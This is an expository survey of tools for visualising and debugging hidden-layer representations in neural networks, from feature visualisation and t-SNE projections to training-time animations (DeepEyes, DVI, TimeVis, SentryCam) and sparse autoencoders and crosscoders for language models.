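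If $R$ is instead the sum of the squared pixel values, the best picture is $x_i = w_{ij}/(2\lambda)$, in which each pixel's shade is proportional to its weight. Both pictures are correct solutions for the same unit, and they look different because of the choice of restriction.

In deep networks, unrestricted maximisation tends to produce noisy patterns that mean nothing to a person. Programs therefore shift and rotate the picture at random during the search, to filter out patterns that activate the unit only at one exact position. They may also make several pictures for the same unit and reward differences between them, in case the unit responds to more than one thing. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) ask in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* whether these attractive pictures still show what the network responds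 to.

### Can people predict a unit's response from these images?

Borowski and colleagues tested this with InceptionV1, an older image classifier also known as GoogLeNet. Participants saw nine images that strongly excite a unit and nine that do the opposite, then chose which of two new photographs would also excite the unit strongly. Guessing would give 50%. Ten people got 82% right with synthetic images and 92% with natural photographs from the dataset, and answered about 3.7 seconds faster with the photographs. In a second experiment with 23 people, the scores were 72% and 91%. Experts did no better than laypeople.

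So synthetic images contain useful information, but less than the simpler display of photographs does. Photographs arguably have an unfair advantage when the test also consists of photographs, but Borowski and colleagues reply that users mostly want to explain how a network handles natural inputs. A better defence of synthetic images is that they should separate what the network responds to from what merely appears alongside it, for example by showing an eye without a face. This test did not require that distinction.

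In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested whether feature visualizations help people understand what causes a unit to activate. They took a photograph that strongly excites a unit and made two copies, each with a square patch covering a different area. Participants had to choose the copy that would excite the unit more. For example, someone who knows that a unit responds to eyes should choose the copy in which the eyes are visible.

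The participants were 323 crowd workers and two of the authors. The crowd workers were right 68% of the time with synthetic images, 66% to 67% with natural photographs or other kinds of reference image, and 60% with no reference images. The simple rule "choose the copy in which the main object is less covered" is right 63% of the time. Showing synthetic and natural images together was no better than showing either alone. The synthetic images had no measurable advantage over the other reference images, even though this task should suit them best. However, the patches had a fixed size and shape, so they may have been too crude to reveal a precise understanding.

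Both experiments used one network. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the first kind of test on nine networks, with 767 units and more than 1,900 participants. Accuracy with natural photographs was about 80%, and synthetic images were less helpful for every network. Newer and larger networks were no easier to understand than GoogLeNet.

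They then made the task slightly harder for two of the networks by having participants compare photographs at around the 99th percentile of the unit's activations, instead of the most extreme ones in the dataset. Accuracy with natural examples fell sharply, and with synthetic images it fell almost to chance. This is a serious limitation for debugging, because most inputs produce far less extreme activations. A developer who has seen a unit's top nine pictures knows something about its strongest responses, but perhaps little about how it responds to most inputs.

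### Feature visualisations of the wrong feature

A synthetic image can also be completely misleading. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, altered InceptionV1 so that its feature visualisations had nothing to do with its normal work. In one example, they wanted a unit that responds to feathers in photographs but whose feature visualisation shows a doughnut. They used the network's existing feather unit, with activation $F$, and its doughnut unit, with activation $D$. They also trained a small classifier whose output $E$ is 1 for natural photographs and 0 for the pictures that arise during activation maximisation. The new unit's activation is in effect

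$$A = \max(0,\; D - kE) + \max\big(0,\; F - k(1-E)\big)$$

where $k$ is a very large number. For a photograph, $E = 1$, so the first term is zero and $A = F$. During activation maximisation, $E = 0$, the second term is zero, and $A = D$. The program therefore climbs toward a doughnut.

The classifier can easily tell visualisations from photographs, because activation maximisation starts from noise and never produces anything like a photograph. It was right 99.49% of the time. When Geirhos and colleagues used the circuit to replace the visualisations of the whole last layer, the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A small variation of the circuit made the units' visualisations show the Mona Lisa.

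A different method needs no classifier. Synthetic images usually activate a unit much more strongly than any photograph does, so Geirhos and colleagues added units that stay at zero until the activation exceeds the range photographs produce. In ResNet-50, this made the visualisations of all 512 units in a layer almost identical without changing the network's accuracy.

An engineer debugging her own network has no reason to sabotage it, and Geirhos and colleagues concede that such deception may rarely be plausible. However, they also tested ordinary networks. If a synthetic "cat" explains well how the network recognises cats, it should activate mostly the same units as a photograph of a cat as it passes through the network. They found that synthetic images largely take different paths from photographs. They also proved that feature visualisation is guaranteed to be reliable only for a very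 small set of functions, and only if the user already knows a lot about the network.

They still consider feature visualisations useful for analysing hidden layers, and suggest designing networks whose structure makes the visualisations more reliable. Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues are less optimistic in their 2026 paper on ChannelExplorer. They describe activation maximisation as mostly educational or interpretative and say that it cannot directly identify errors in a model. Their own tool uses real inputs instead.

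### Projections of a whole layer

In a projection, each point is one input, and inputs with similar activations should be close together. For the clothing classifier, the program starts with 128 activations per picture and has to find two coordinates for each. Many tools use t-SNE, a method that first computes a number $p_{ij}$ for every pair of inputs, which is high if they are near neighbours in the original activations. It computes a similar number $q_{ij}$ from their positions on the screen and then moves the points to minimise

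$$\sum_{i \neq j} p_{ij}\,\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

The sum grows much more when near neighbours end up far apart on the screen than when distant inputs end up close together. t-SNE therefore preserves small neighbourhoods well, but the distance between two clusters may mean very little.

Rauber, Fadel and colleagues (2016), in *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks*, used t-SNE to study how networks separate classes. They projected 2,000 test images at a time and coloured the points by class. They measured the separation with the neighbourhood hit, which is the share of a point's six nearest neighbours on the screen that belong to the same class, averaged over all points. With ten classes, randomly placed points would score around 10%.

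The datasets included MNIST (handwritten digits) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). The fully connected networks below have four hidden layers of 1,000 units each.

| What the projection shows | Neighbourhood hit |
|---|---|
| MNIST, raw pixels | 89.1% |
| MNIST, last hidden layer before training | 83.8% |
| MNIST, last hidden layer after training | 98.4% |
| SVHN, last hidden layer before training | 20.9% |
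| SVHN, first hidden layer after training | 52.8% |
| SVHN, last hidden layer after training | 67.0% |
| SVHN, last hidden layer of a trained convolutional network | 85.0% |

Training improves the separation on both datasets, and in the trained SVHN network the last layer separates the digits better than the first. The convolutional network also classifies more accurately, at 93.8% compared with 77.4%. But the untrained MNIST network already scores 83.8% with random weights, because the digits are easy to tell apart even as raw pixels. A user who saw neat clusters in a single projection could easily credit the network with separation that was already in the data, so a projection from before training is a useful comparison.

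In the SVHN projections, each digit also unexpectedly formed two clusters, one for dark digits on a light background and one for light digits on a dark background. Rauber and colleagues suspected that this distinction made the task harder, so they removed it by converting the images to outlines. The double clusters disappeared, and accuracy rose by 3.96 percentage points for the fully connected network and 0.65 points for the convolutional one. This is good evidence that the clusters were real and that seeing them was useful.

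Projections can reveal faulty data too. In the convolutional network's projection of the training images, only two points were misclassified, and one of them had the wrong label. With ChannelExplorer, Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues projected 50 images from a class called "tiger cat" and found a small group far from the rest, which were pictures of tigers. In both cases, someone still had to look at the pictures to recognise the problem.

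### ActiVis at Facebook

ActiVis combines a projection with a table of activations. Kahng, Andrews and colleagues (2017) developed it in design sessions with more than 15 engineers, researchers and data scientists at Facebook, which deployed it on its internal machine learning platform. Once a developer adds a few lines of code to save the necessary data during training, colleagues can open the display without writing any code.

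The table has a column for each unit. A row can be one input, a whole class, or any subset that the user defines. In a scenario from Kahng and colleagues, a user has trained a network to sort questions into six types, such as requests for a number or for a description. The rows for the six types look clearly different, which suggests that the network separates them well, but the types overlap in the projection. This can happen because each row averages many questions, and the averages can differ even when the individual questions are mixed together.

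The projection shows Susan that something is wrong, but she has to read the misclassified questions to find out what. Many begin with "What is", like "What is the diameter of a golf ball?", and the network misclassifies them as requests for a description. She adds a row for all questions that begin this way, finds no clear pattern in it, and decides to train new models that consider longer sequences of words.

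### How a projection can invent or hide clusters

Two dimensions are often too few to represent the distances between inputs in a layer. In a layer with 128 units, up to 129 inputs can all be equally far from one another, but on a flat screen at most three points can. Any projection of ten equidistant inputs onto the screen must therefore place some closer together than others, and a user may see groups where there are none.

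PCA, a simpler method, can instead make separate classes look mixed, because it keeps only the two directions in which the activations vary most. Suppose brightness and size cause most of the variation in a layer, while a third direction cleanly separates sandals from sneakers. PCA drops the third direction, so sandals and sneakers overlap in the plot.

Class labels help readers judge whether clusters are real, because t-SNE never receives the labels. Clusters that match them are unlikely to be accidental. However, Rauber and colleagues point out that classes that overlap on the screen may still be easy to separate. Conclusions about a single outlier or about clusters that match no label are the riskiest, because these patterns may vanish when t-SNE runs again from a different random start.

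A user can check any of this against the original activations:

- **Neighbours.** For each input, find the six nearest neighbours in the original activations and the six nearest on the screen, and count how many are in both lists. Where few are, the picture is unreliable. Rauber and colleagues recommend discarding the parts of a projection that score badly on such measures.
- **Class separation.** Compute the neighbourhood hit from the original activations as well. If it is high there but low on the screen, the projection is hiding the separation.
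- **Clusters.** Run a clustering algorithm on the original activations and see whether it finds the same groups.

ChannelExplorer has the clustering check built in. It outlines each group that the algorithm finds before projection, so a point that t-SNE has placed far from its group still appears inside the group's outline. It can also compare two images without projection. It lists each image's most active channels in a layer, then divides the number of channels on both lists by the number on at least one. In one example, two images shared 193 of 1,364 channels, a similarity of 0.14.

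Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues tested the tool with nine graduate students, who looked at 25 images from five classes. All of them identified white sharks and tiger sharks as the pair the network separates least well. Different t-SNE layouts had little effect on which layers they considered problematic. When asked for misleading channels, they all chose from the bottom half of the heatmap, which the tool had already sorted by how well each channel separates the classes. Removing these channels did not affect the model's performance. The study had no comparison group and no planted fault, so it shows that students can read the displays consistently, but not that the tool would help them find an error faster.

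### Finding clusters without a projection

*HOLE* (Athreya and Rosen, 2025) avoids the problem by looking for clusters only in the original activations. It connects any two inputs whose activations are closer than some threshold, and inputs linked by a chain of connections form a cluster. At a very low threshold, every input is its own cluster. As the threshold rises, clusters merge until only one is left. A flow diagram shows which classes stay separate and up to what threshold. *HOLE* uses PCA to position points in one view, but it draws the cluster boundaries from the full activations.

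To choose a threshold, HOLE scores the clusters in two ways. Purity is the share of inputs that belong to the most common class in their cluster. Homogeneity is the share of inputs that are in the cluster containing the most members of their class, so it is low when classes are scattered over many clusters. HOLE picks the threshold with the highest weighted average of the two scores, with purity weighted at 70%.

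Athreya and Rosen applied this to a vision transformer, a newer type of image classifier, with 20 test images from each of the ten classes in CIFAR-10. Homogeneity stayed near 0.05 through the early and middle layers, then rose to 0.77 in layer 10 and 0.87 in layer 11. Purity was above 0.95 in every layer, but this means little in the early layers because almost every one of the 200 images was its own cluster there, and a cluster with one image is always pure.

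The low homogeneity score of 0.05 may understate how much information the early layers contain about the classes. A single image halfway between two classes can merge their clusters, even if a simple boundary would separate nearly all the other images.

The method can still detect changes that barely affect accuracy. When Athreya and Rosen stored the network's weights in a less precise format to save memory, accuracy fell from 96% to 94%, while homogeneity in layer 10 fell from 0.71 to 0.61. They analysed only trained networks, but suggest applying HOLE during training to find the epoch when the classes first separate.

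## How do the tools show features changing during training?

The simplest way to show a hidden layer changing is to run a probe set through every checkpoint, draw a projection of the layer each time, and play the pictures as an animation. The dots in the animation can move even when the network has learned nothing, but viewers will naturally take the movement for learning.

### The alignment problem

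Suppose a projection places four inputs at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) in one epoch, and the next epoch's picture is the same but turned by 90 degrees. Each dot appears to move about 1.41 units, although every distance between the dots is unchanged. t-SNE doesn't prevent this, because its score for a picture depends only on the distances between dots, so a turned or mirrored picture scores the same as the original.

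*NeuroMapper* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes the same problem in real networks, where separate projections can also stretch differently in different places. Turning the second picture back would fix the four-point example, but not the uneven stretching.

The activations themselves can also rotate, which is a real change. If the four points are the activations of a layer with two units, the first unit responds most strongly to the first input before the rotation and to the fourth input after it. A display of that unit's top examples would show a new feature, even though the layer separates the inputs as well as before.

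### Comparing epochs with CKA

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two epochs without drawing a picture. Let $X$ be a table of activations from the first epoch, with one row per input and one column per unit, and $Y$ the same table from the second epoch. After subtracting each column's mean, linear CKA is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

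where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1, and rotating either table does not affect it. For the four points, $X^{\top}X$ and $Y^{\top}Y$ both have 2 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, so each has a norm of $\sqrt{8}$. The squared norm of $Y^{\top}X$ is 8, and CKA is 8/8 = 1.

CKA can miss an important change if it affects only a small part of the variation in a layer's activations. Suppose one unit in a layer tracks brightness, while another, with a third of the spread, separates sandals from sneakers. In the next epoch, the second unit responds to something unrelated, so the layer no longer separates the two kinds of shoe. If the three signals are uncorrelated, CKA between the two epochs is still 81/82, or about 0.99.

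CKA can also exaggerate a change. For a layer with one unit, linear CKA is the squared correlation between the old and new activations, which a single outlier can distort. If 50 pictures have an activation of 1 and 50 have −1, and one picture's activation then jumps from 1 to 101, CKA falls to 0.04 although the other 99 activations have not changed. And because CKA is a single number, it doesn't show which inputs' activations changed.

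### DeepEyes: waiting until a layer is stable

*DeepEyes* (Pezzotti, Höllt and colleagues, 2018) largely avoids the alignment problem. It displays summary figures for each layer while the network trains, and the user draws a projection only once a layer has settled.

For each batch, DeepEyes samples small patches of the input images and records how strongly each filter in a layer responds to them. It divides the activations for a patch by their sum, which gives shares $p_1,\dots,p_K$ for the layer's $K$ filters, and computes the perplexity:

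$$\exp\Big(-\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\ln p_k\Big)$$

For each layer, DeepEyes draws a histogram of perplexity values and marks in red and green how the histogram is changing. Perplexity is low when only a few of the layer's filters respond to a patch. In a layer with four filters, activations of 8, 0, 0 and 0 give a perplexity of 1, while activations of 2, 2, 2 and 2 give 4. In a small network for handwritten digits, the first layer became more specific within ten steps, while the second became less specific as it responded to the changes in the first. By step 300 the first layer's histogram had stopped changing and the second's was changing only slightly.

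Features can change while the histogram stays steady. Perplexity depends on how many filters respond and how evenly, but not on which ones, so two filters could swap patterns without changing it.

DeepEyes also has a heatmap for finding degenerate filters, which either never respond or respond to everything. After 100 steps, 10 of the 20 filters in the first layer of the digit network had very low activations, and several others were active on every input. Accuracy stayed at 98.2% when Pezzotti and colleagues cut this layer to 10 filters and a later layer from 500 units to 100.

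They also examined a network that Veta and colleagues, an outside team, had built to find dividing cells in images of tumour tissue. The projection showed that the classes were already separate in the first fully connected layer, so Pezzotti and colleagues removed that layer and retrained the network. Accuracy stayed at 95.9%. Veta's team replied that they had reached the same conclusions through several blind modifications of their network. This helps confirm the finding, although they reached it without DeepEyes.

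In both cases the network was too large, which wastes computation but doesn't make the predictions wrong. A third example is closer to a training fault. Pezzotti and colleagues studied an object-recognition network while it was learning to recognise image styles instead. In its fifth convolutional layer, a growing number of patches activated no filter, and many came from images labelled "Geometric Composition". They concluded that the layer needed to learn new patterns, but did not report retraining the network to test this.

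### DeepTracker: linking weight changes to images

In *DeepTracker*, Liu, Cui and colleagues (2018) look for the moments when a network's predictions change and the filters that changed at the same time. They studied ResNet-50 as it trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Every 1,600 steps, they saved the weights, the gradients and the results for 50,000 validation images. They did not save activations, so DeepTracker shows that a filter has changed but not what it responds to.

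DeepTracker records a one each time an image is classified correctly and a zero each time it is not. If an image has had the same result for the last $k$ records and then flips, it adds one point to its class's anomaly score at that step. A second rule counts images that flip and then keep the new result for $k$ records. A high score means that many images of one class flipped at the same step. DeepTracker then lists the filters that changed most at that step, and a grid of layers and classes shows which filters appear on several lists.

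In one case, the network changed its classification of nearly all the mushroom images between two consecutive records, and their classifications were more stable afterward. The few that the network kept getting wrong were white or orange, while the ones it got right were red. Colour was apparently an important feature for this class, which the overall error curve could not have shown.

Liu and colleagues also found that two of the 64 filters in the first layer never changed during training. The experts working with the team suspected that a high initial learning rate had pushed these filters into a state where they output zero for essentially every input, which would leave them with no gradient and no way to recover. Setting the two filters' weights to zero had no effect on performance, whereas doing the same to randomly chosen filters in that layer caused a few thousand more errors. The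 experts removed the two filters from the network. They thought a lower initial learning rate would prevent the problem, but did not report a run that confirmed this.

The links between filters and classes were less well supported. Two filters changed sharply at two steps during a period when the network was recognising gongs relatively well, so the experts suspected they were important for that class. When the team switched both filters off, performance on gongs did not change. The same happened with filters that seemed to be linked to grass and curved shapes. ResNet-50 has a lot of redundancy, so other filters may have compensated. But DeepTracker always lists the filters that changed most, whether or not they caused the flips, and each record covers 1,600 weight updates, so a filter changing in the same record as the flips is weak evidence that it caused them.

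Liu and colleagues showed the system to about 20 experts at a workshop and let 12 others from an image search project try it. The feedback was positive, and the search team asked to use it on their own data. Neither group had to diagnose a problem whose answer was already known. Liu and colleagues acknowledge a gap between finding patterns and making training faster.

### InstanceFlow: following one example's predictions

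DeepTracker records whether a classification is wrong, but not which wrong class the network chose. *InstanceFlow* (Pühringer, Hinterreiter and Streit, 2020) displays the predicted class of every example at every epoch. It draws bands whose thickness shows how many examples move from one class to another, and a user can trace a single example through them. InstanceFlow needs only the predictions, so strictly speaking it is a black-box tool applied at each epoch. It has no alignment problem, because the class "truck" means the same thing in every epoch.

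A table ranks the examples by three measures. For an example $i$, with $n$ classes and $k$ epochs, they are

$$S(i)=\frac{\text{number of epochs with a wrong prediction for } i}{k}$$

$$V(i)=\frac{\text{number of different classes predicted for } i}{n}$$

$$F(i)=\frac{\text{number of times the prediction for } i \text{ changes}}{k-1}$$

Suppose a network with ten classes predicts "car, car, truck, truck, truck" for a car over five epochs. The misclassification score $S$ is 0.6, the variability $V$ is 0.2 and the frequency $F$ is 0.25. For "car, truck, car, truck, truck", $S$ and $V$ are the same but $F$ is 0.75. The frequency therefore distinguishes a network that changes its prediction once from one that keeps switching.

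Pühringer and colleagues describe a developer whose network confuses cars and trucks in CIFAR-10. When the developer sorts the images by high misclassification and low variability, old, bulky cars come up. The network classified these correctly in early epochs, then began labeling them as trucks, one after another. Meanwhile, it learned to classify many modern cars correctly and continued to do so. The developer suspects the network has come to rely on features of modern cars and could add more old cars to the training set. Pühringer and colleagues did not test this remedy and report no user study. They say the display gets cluttered with more than about 100 selected examples or 15 classes.

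### NeuroMapper: aligning neighbouring epochs

NeuroMapper returns to projections and tackles the alignment problem directly. It uses AlignedUMAP, a variant of UMAP, which is a projection method that preserves neighbourhoods much as t-SNE does. AlignedUMAP computes the pictures for all epochs together and penalises movement between neighbouring ones. In outline, it minimises

$$\sum_t L_{\text{UMAP}}(Y_t)+\lambda\sum_t\sum_i\lVert y_i^{t+1}-y_i^t\rVert^2$$

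where $Y_t$ is the picture for epoch $t$, $y_i^t$ is the position of input $i$ in it, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. In the four-point example, the turned picture has a penalty of $8\lambda$ and the unturned one has none, so the method chooses the unturned one. The risk is that a strong penalty also suppresses real movement.

Zhou and colleagues used NeuroMapper to show how a ResNet-50 represented 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. In a well-fitted network, the classes formed distinct groups in the fourth block. In an overfitted one, which had adapted too closely to its training data, the groups split into smaller clusters. Groups can also split for other reasons. The house numbers that Rauber and colleagues projected formed two clusters per digit because some digits were dark and others light. Zhou and colleagues present NeuroMapper as ongoing work and did not evaluate it with users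 or planted faults.

### DeepVisualInsight: showing decision boundaries too

*DeepVisualInsight* (DVI; Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) also shows the network's decisions. It draws each image as a dot coloured by its label, on a background coloured by the class the network would predict there. For example, a red dot on a brown background is a cat image that the network classifies as a dog. White areas mark the boundaries between classes.

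For every epoch, DVI trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then approximately reconstructs it. The encoder turns the 512 activations of a late layer in the classifier into two screen coordinates. The decoder turns any two coordinates back into 512 activations. To colour a spot on the screen, DVI decodes its coordinates and passes the result to the rest of the classifier.

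Yang and colleagues require four properties of this picture. The encoder should preserve neighbours, so images with similar activations should stay close together on the screen. For this DVI uses the UMAP loss

$$\sum_{i,j}\left[p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}+(1-p_{ij})\log\frac{1-p_{ij}}{1-q_{ij}}\right]$$

where $p_{ij}$ measures how similar two inputs are in the original activations and $q_{ij}$ how close they are on the screen. The first part is the same as in t-SNE, and the second penalises placing dissimilar inputs close together.

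DVI also aims to preserve distances to the decision boundary. It finds points on the boundary by blending two training images that the network assigns to different classes, adjusting the mixture until the network's top two scores are nearly equal. It includes these points when it computes the UMAP loss, so an image near the boundary between cats and dogs should also appear near it on the screen.

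The third property is that the decoder should restore the original activations, or the background colours will be wrong. With $N$ images and $h$ activations per image, the loss is

$$L_{\text{rec}}=\frac1{Nh}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{m=1}^{h}(1+g_{im})\,(x_{im}-\hat x_{im})^2$$

where $x_{im}$ is an activation, $\hat x_{im}$ is its restored value, and $g_{im}$ measures how strongly it affects the top two class scores. Errors that could change the prediction therefore count more.

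Finally, the picture should be continuous over time. An image that keeps the same neighbours from one epoch to the next should stay in about the same place. DVI starts each autoencoder from the previous one's weights and adds the loss

$$L_t=\Big(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}s_i\Big)\lVert W_t-W_{t-1}\rVert^2$$

where $s_i$ is the share of its nearest neighbours that image $i$ has kept and $W_t$ is the autoencoder's weights. The total loss adds the UMAP loss, $L_{\text{rec}}$ and $0.3\,L_t$. Because $L_t$ uses an average over all images, it cannot hold one dot still and let another move. If most images are stable, it resists change for all of them.

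### DVI's scores and case studies

Yang and colleagues compared DVI with PCA, t-SNE, UMAP and DeepView, an earlier method for drawing decision boundaries. They used a ResNet18 on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, the clothing dataset from the TensorFlow tutorial.

t-SNE preserved the neighbours of training images much better than any other method, but it cannot place new images or colour the background. UMAP was about as good as DVI at preserving neighbours and predictions, and clearly worse at preserving distances to the boundary. DeepView could handle only about 1,000 images, and with that many its predictions often changed after the return trip. DVI took 13 minutes to train for one epoch of CIFAR-10, compared with 50 seconds for UMAP, though it was far faster at turning screen positions back into activations.

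To measure continuity, Yang and colleagues correlated how many neighbours an image keeps with how far its dot moves. The more negative the correlation, the better. They also gave UMAP the advantage of carrying weights over from one epoch to the next. The results for test images were:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| UMAP with weights carried over | −0.448 | −0.578 | −0.613 |
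| DVI without the continuity loss | −0.460 | −0.466 | −0.286 |
| Full DVI | −0.498 | −0.611 | −0.632 |

The continuity loss clearly helps DVI on two of the datasets, but the full method is only slightly better than UMAP. Even the best correlation leaves much of the dots' movement unexplained by changes in their neighbours.

In one case study, Yang and colleagues gave 10% of the CIFAR-10 images wrong labels. Correctly labelled images moved smoothly into the territory of their label within the first few epochs. The mislabelled ones stayed in their original territory much longer, and some moved only near the end, when the network was presumably memorising them. This is a promising way to find wrong labels, but the team already knew which labels were wrong and so which dots to highlight. An unusual but correctly labelled image might also move late.

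Another case study used DVI to compare methods for choosing which unlabelled images a person should label next. As their designers intended, one method chose images spread across the whole visualisation and another chose images near the boundaries. DVI therefore confirmed known behaviour and revealed no fault.

A third example follows a network as it trains on adversarial images, which are altered to fool it. Over three rounds, accuracy on adversarial images rose from 51.3% to 68.8%, while accuracy on ordinary test images fell from 92.3% to 89.9%. DVI showed one test image being pulled into the wrong class's region along with its ten nearest adversarial neighbours. The accuracy figures alone show the trade-off, but the animation adds a plausible account of how it affects a particular image.

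### TimeVis and the false movement in DVI

The DVI team soon found that some movement in its animations was false. In *Temporality Spatialization*, Yang, Lin and colleagues examined epochs 97 to 100 of a CIFAR-10 run, when the network had practically stopped changing. One dot moved back and forth on the screen although its activations and neighbours stayed the same. A "bird" region also appeared beside the cats, although no bird images had moved closer to cats in the original activations. A user could easily have concluded that training was unstable. The animation also made the opposite error, showing a dot standing still while its activations changed a lot.

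Their new tool, TimeVis, trains one autoencoder for the whole run. It links each image to its neighbours in the same epoch and to its most similar versions in other epochs, then projects everything together. The single encoder always maps identical activations to the same point, which rules out the back-and-forth movement in the example.

TimeVis is also much faster than DVI, because it trains only once and on a representative sample of the images. It took 67 minutes for 160 epochs of CIFAR-10, compared with almost 14 hours for DVI. TimeVis was better at preserving the order of an image's distances to its own earlier and later versions, especially late in training. But DVI was better at preserving distances to the decision boundary, and it had the better continuity score on Fashion-MNIST (−0.32 compared with −0.16 for training images).

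Small differences in these scores probably mean little. DVI's continuity score for CIFAR-10 training images is −0.46 in its own paper and −0.24 in the TimeVis paper, perhaps because the settings differed. A more basic problem is that both tools preserve fewer than six of an image's 15 nearest neighbours on average, so most of the dots closest to an image on the screen are not its closest neighbours in the network.

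### DeepDebugger: choosing which dots to watch

Even an accurate animation may contain tens of thousands of dots moving over hundreds of epochs. In *DeepDebugger*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2023) add a system that recommends images whose movement or prediction looks abnormal. The user accepts or rejects its suggestions, and the system adjusts the next ones accordingly. They report that the system was 5 to 10 times as accurate as the baselines at finding images of interest and still worked when 10% of the user's feedback was wrong.

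They also tested it with 16 people on two debugging tasks. The recommendations either reduced completion time by 18.1% or improved performance by 20.3%. This is better evidence than a case study the authors carry out themselves, although 16 people is a small sample. It supports adding recommendations to an animation, but doesn't establish that the animation is better than simpler displays or an automatic list of suspicious images.

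### SentryCam: drawing the picture during training

DVI falls further and further behind a network as it trains, and TimeVis starts only when training has finished. *Neural Surveillance* (Yang and Dong, 2024) introduced SentryCam, which is meant to keep up with training. It compares each new epoch with only a few earlier ones, such as those 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 epochs back, and leaves out images where the sample remains dense enough without them.

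For a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, SentryCam's picture appeared an average of 66 seconds after the checkpoint. The average delay was 85 minutes for TimeVis and almost three and a half hours for DVI. An epoch of training took 11 seconds, so SentryCam would have to process several checkpoints in parallel or skip some to keep the delay from growing. When training used larger photographs of food, SentryCam finished each picture before the next checkpoint arrived.

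SentryCam measures the similarity between epochs by the angle between an image's old and new activations. This measure ignores changes in the activations' overall size but, unlike CKA, is affected by rotation. If the activations themselves had rotated in the four-point example, each input's old and new activations would have a similarity of zero, as though the layer had changed completely.

The older tools also failed in some of Yang and Dong's harder tests. TimeVis could not restore the activations of a ResNet on the food photographs, and DVI failed with a vision transformer on CIFAR-100. On the food photographs, DVI also squeezed a ResNet's dots into one long streak, which made the picture useless even though DVI scored better than SentryCam at preserving the order of changes over time.

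SentryCam's own case study raises a similar doubt. Yang and Dong trained a network on five digit tasks in turn and looked for signs that it was forgetting the earlier ones. In their pictures, data from the first task had lost the most detail. But with one of the two training methods, the network was still 94% accurate on the first task and did worst on the third, at 83%, so an engineer who relied on the pictures would have tried to fix the wrong task.

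Xianglin Yang is the first author of the papers on DVI, TimeVis, DeepDebugger and SentryCam, so all the comparisons between these tools come from people who helped build them. They measured the performance of only 16 users, all in the DeepDebugger study.

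## Do these methods work on large language models?

These methods partly work on large language models. Researchers have followed individual features through the training of language models with about a billion weights, and have used a dataset to predict how training on it would change larger models. But at this scale nobody can look at every unit or draw a projection for every epoch, so the tools need a way to select what to show.

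### More units, fewer checkpoints, different faults

A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of one), and each of its layers computes a list of activations for every token. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers with 14,336 units each, or about 459,000 units in all. These units are usually called neurons in language models. A heatmap like ChannelExplorer's, with one row of pixels per neuron, would fill about 425 ordinary screens.

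Checkpoints are also scarcer. One copy of this model's weights takes about 16 GB, and most developers publish only the finished model. DeepVisualInsight and its successors draw one picture per epoch (one pass through the training data), but a language model often goes through most of its text only once during pre-training, the long first stage of training.

After pre-training comes post-training, which usually includes supervised fine-tuning on example answers and preference training on pairs of better and worse answers. Faults at this stage often appear as unwanted behaviour while accuracy improves. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, a paper from the interpretability company Goodfire, gave Llama-3.1-8B preference training. Its average accuracy on a set of tests rose from 40.4% to 43.4%, but the share of harmful responses on safety tests rose from 15.7%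 to 21.7%. A loss curve cannot show the second change. (Language-model training has ordinary software errors and failing runs as well, which are a job for automatic detectors.)

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. If $x$ is the list of activations for one token, it computes

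$$f=\max(0,\;W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}\,f+b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, and column $w_i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction in which that feature moves the activations. In a common version, training minimises

$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i\,\lVert w_i\rVert$$

The first part makes the copy $\hat x$ accurate, and the second keeps most features at zero.

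A dictionary can contain more features than the layer has units. Suppose a layer with two units represents three features as directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The first unit outputs −0.5 for both the second and third features, so its output alone can't distinguish them. An autoencoder can distinguish them if it uses the three directions for both encoding and decoding, without biases. If only the first feature is present, with strength 2, the activations are (2, 0), and the autoencoder computes feature strengths of 2, 0 and 0 and copies the activations exactly. But if the first two features are both present with strength 1, it computes strengths of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and its copy is half as large as the original. The method therefore works best when few features are active at once.

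Bhalla and colleagues trained a dictionary of about 65,000 features for one layer of Llama-3.1-8B. They kept an average of 128 features per token instead of using a penalty. The dictionary's copy of the activations captured 83% of their variation on the preference data, so anyone who looks only at the features misses the other 17%. They had GPT-5-mini name each feature from texts that activate it strongly. This has the same weakness as the older method of showing top examples to a person, because it leaves out less extreme activations.

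Dictionaries can also split one concept into several features, such as one for bold text in Markdown and another for bold text in LaTeX. Bhalla and colleagues therefore grouped features that tend to be active together.

### Crosscoders: one dictionary for several checkpoints

If a researcher trains a separate autoencoder for each checkpoint, feature 500 in one dictionary has nothing to do with feature 500 in the next. A crosscoder avoids this by learning a single list of features for all the checkpoints, with a separate encoder and decoder for each checkpoint $c$:

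$$f=\max\Big(0,\;\sum_c W^c_{\text{enc}}\,x_c+b_{\text{enc}}\Big),\qquad \hat x_c=W^c_{\text{dec}}\,f+b^c_{\text{dec}}$$

If a feature's column in $W^c_{\text{dec}}$ is close to zero, the feature is practically absent from checkpoint $c$.

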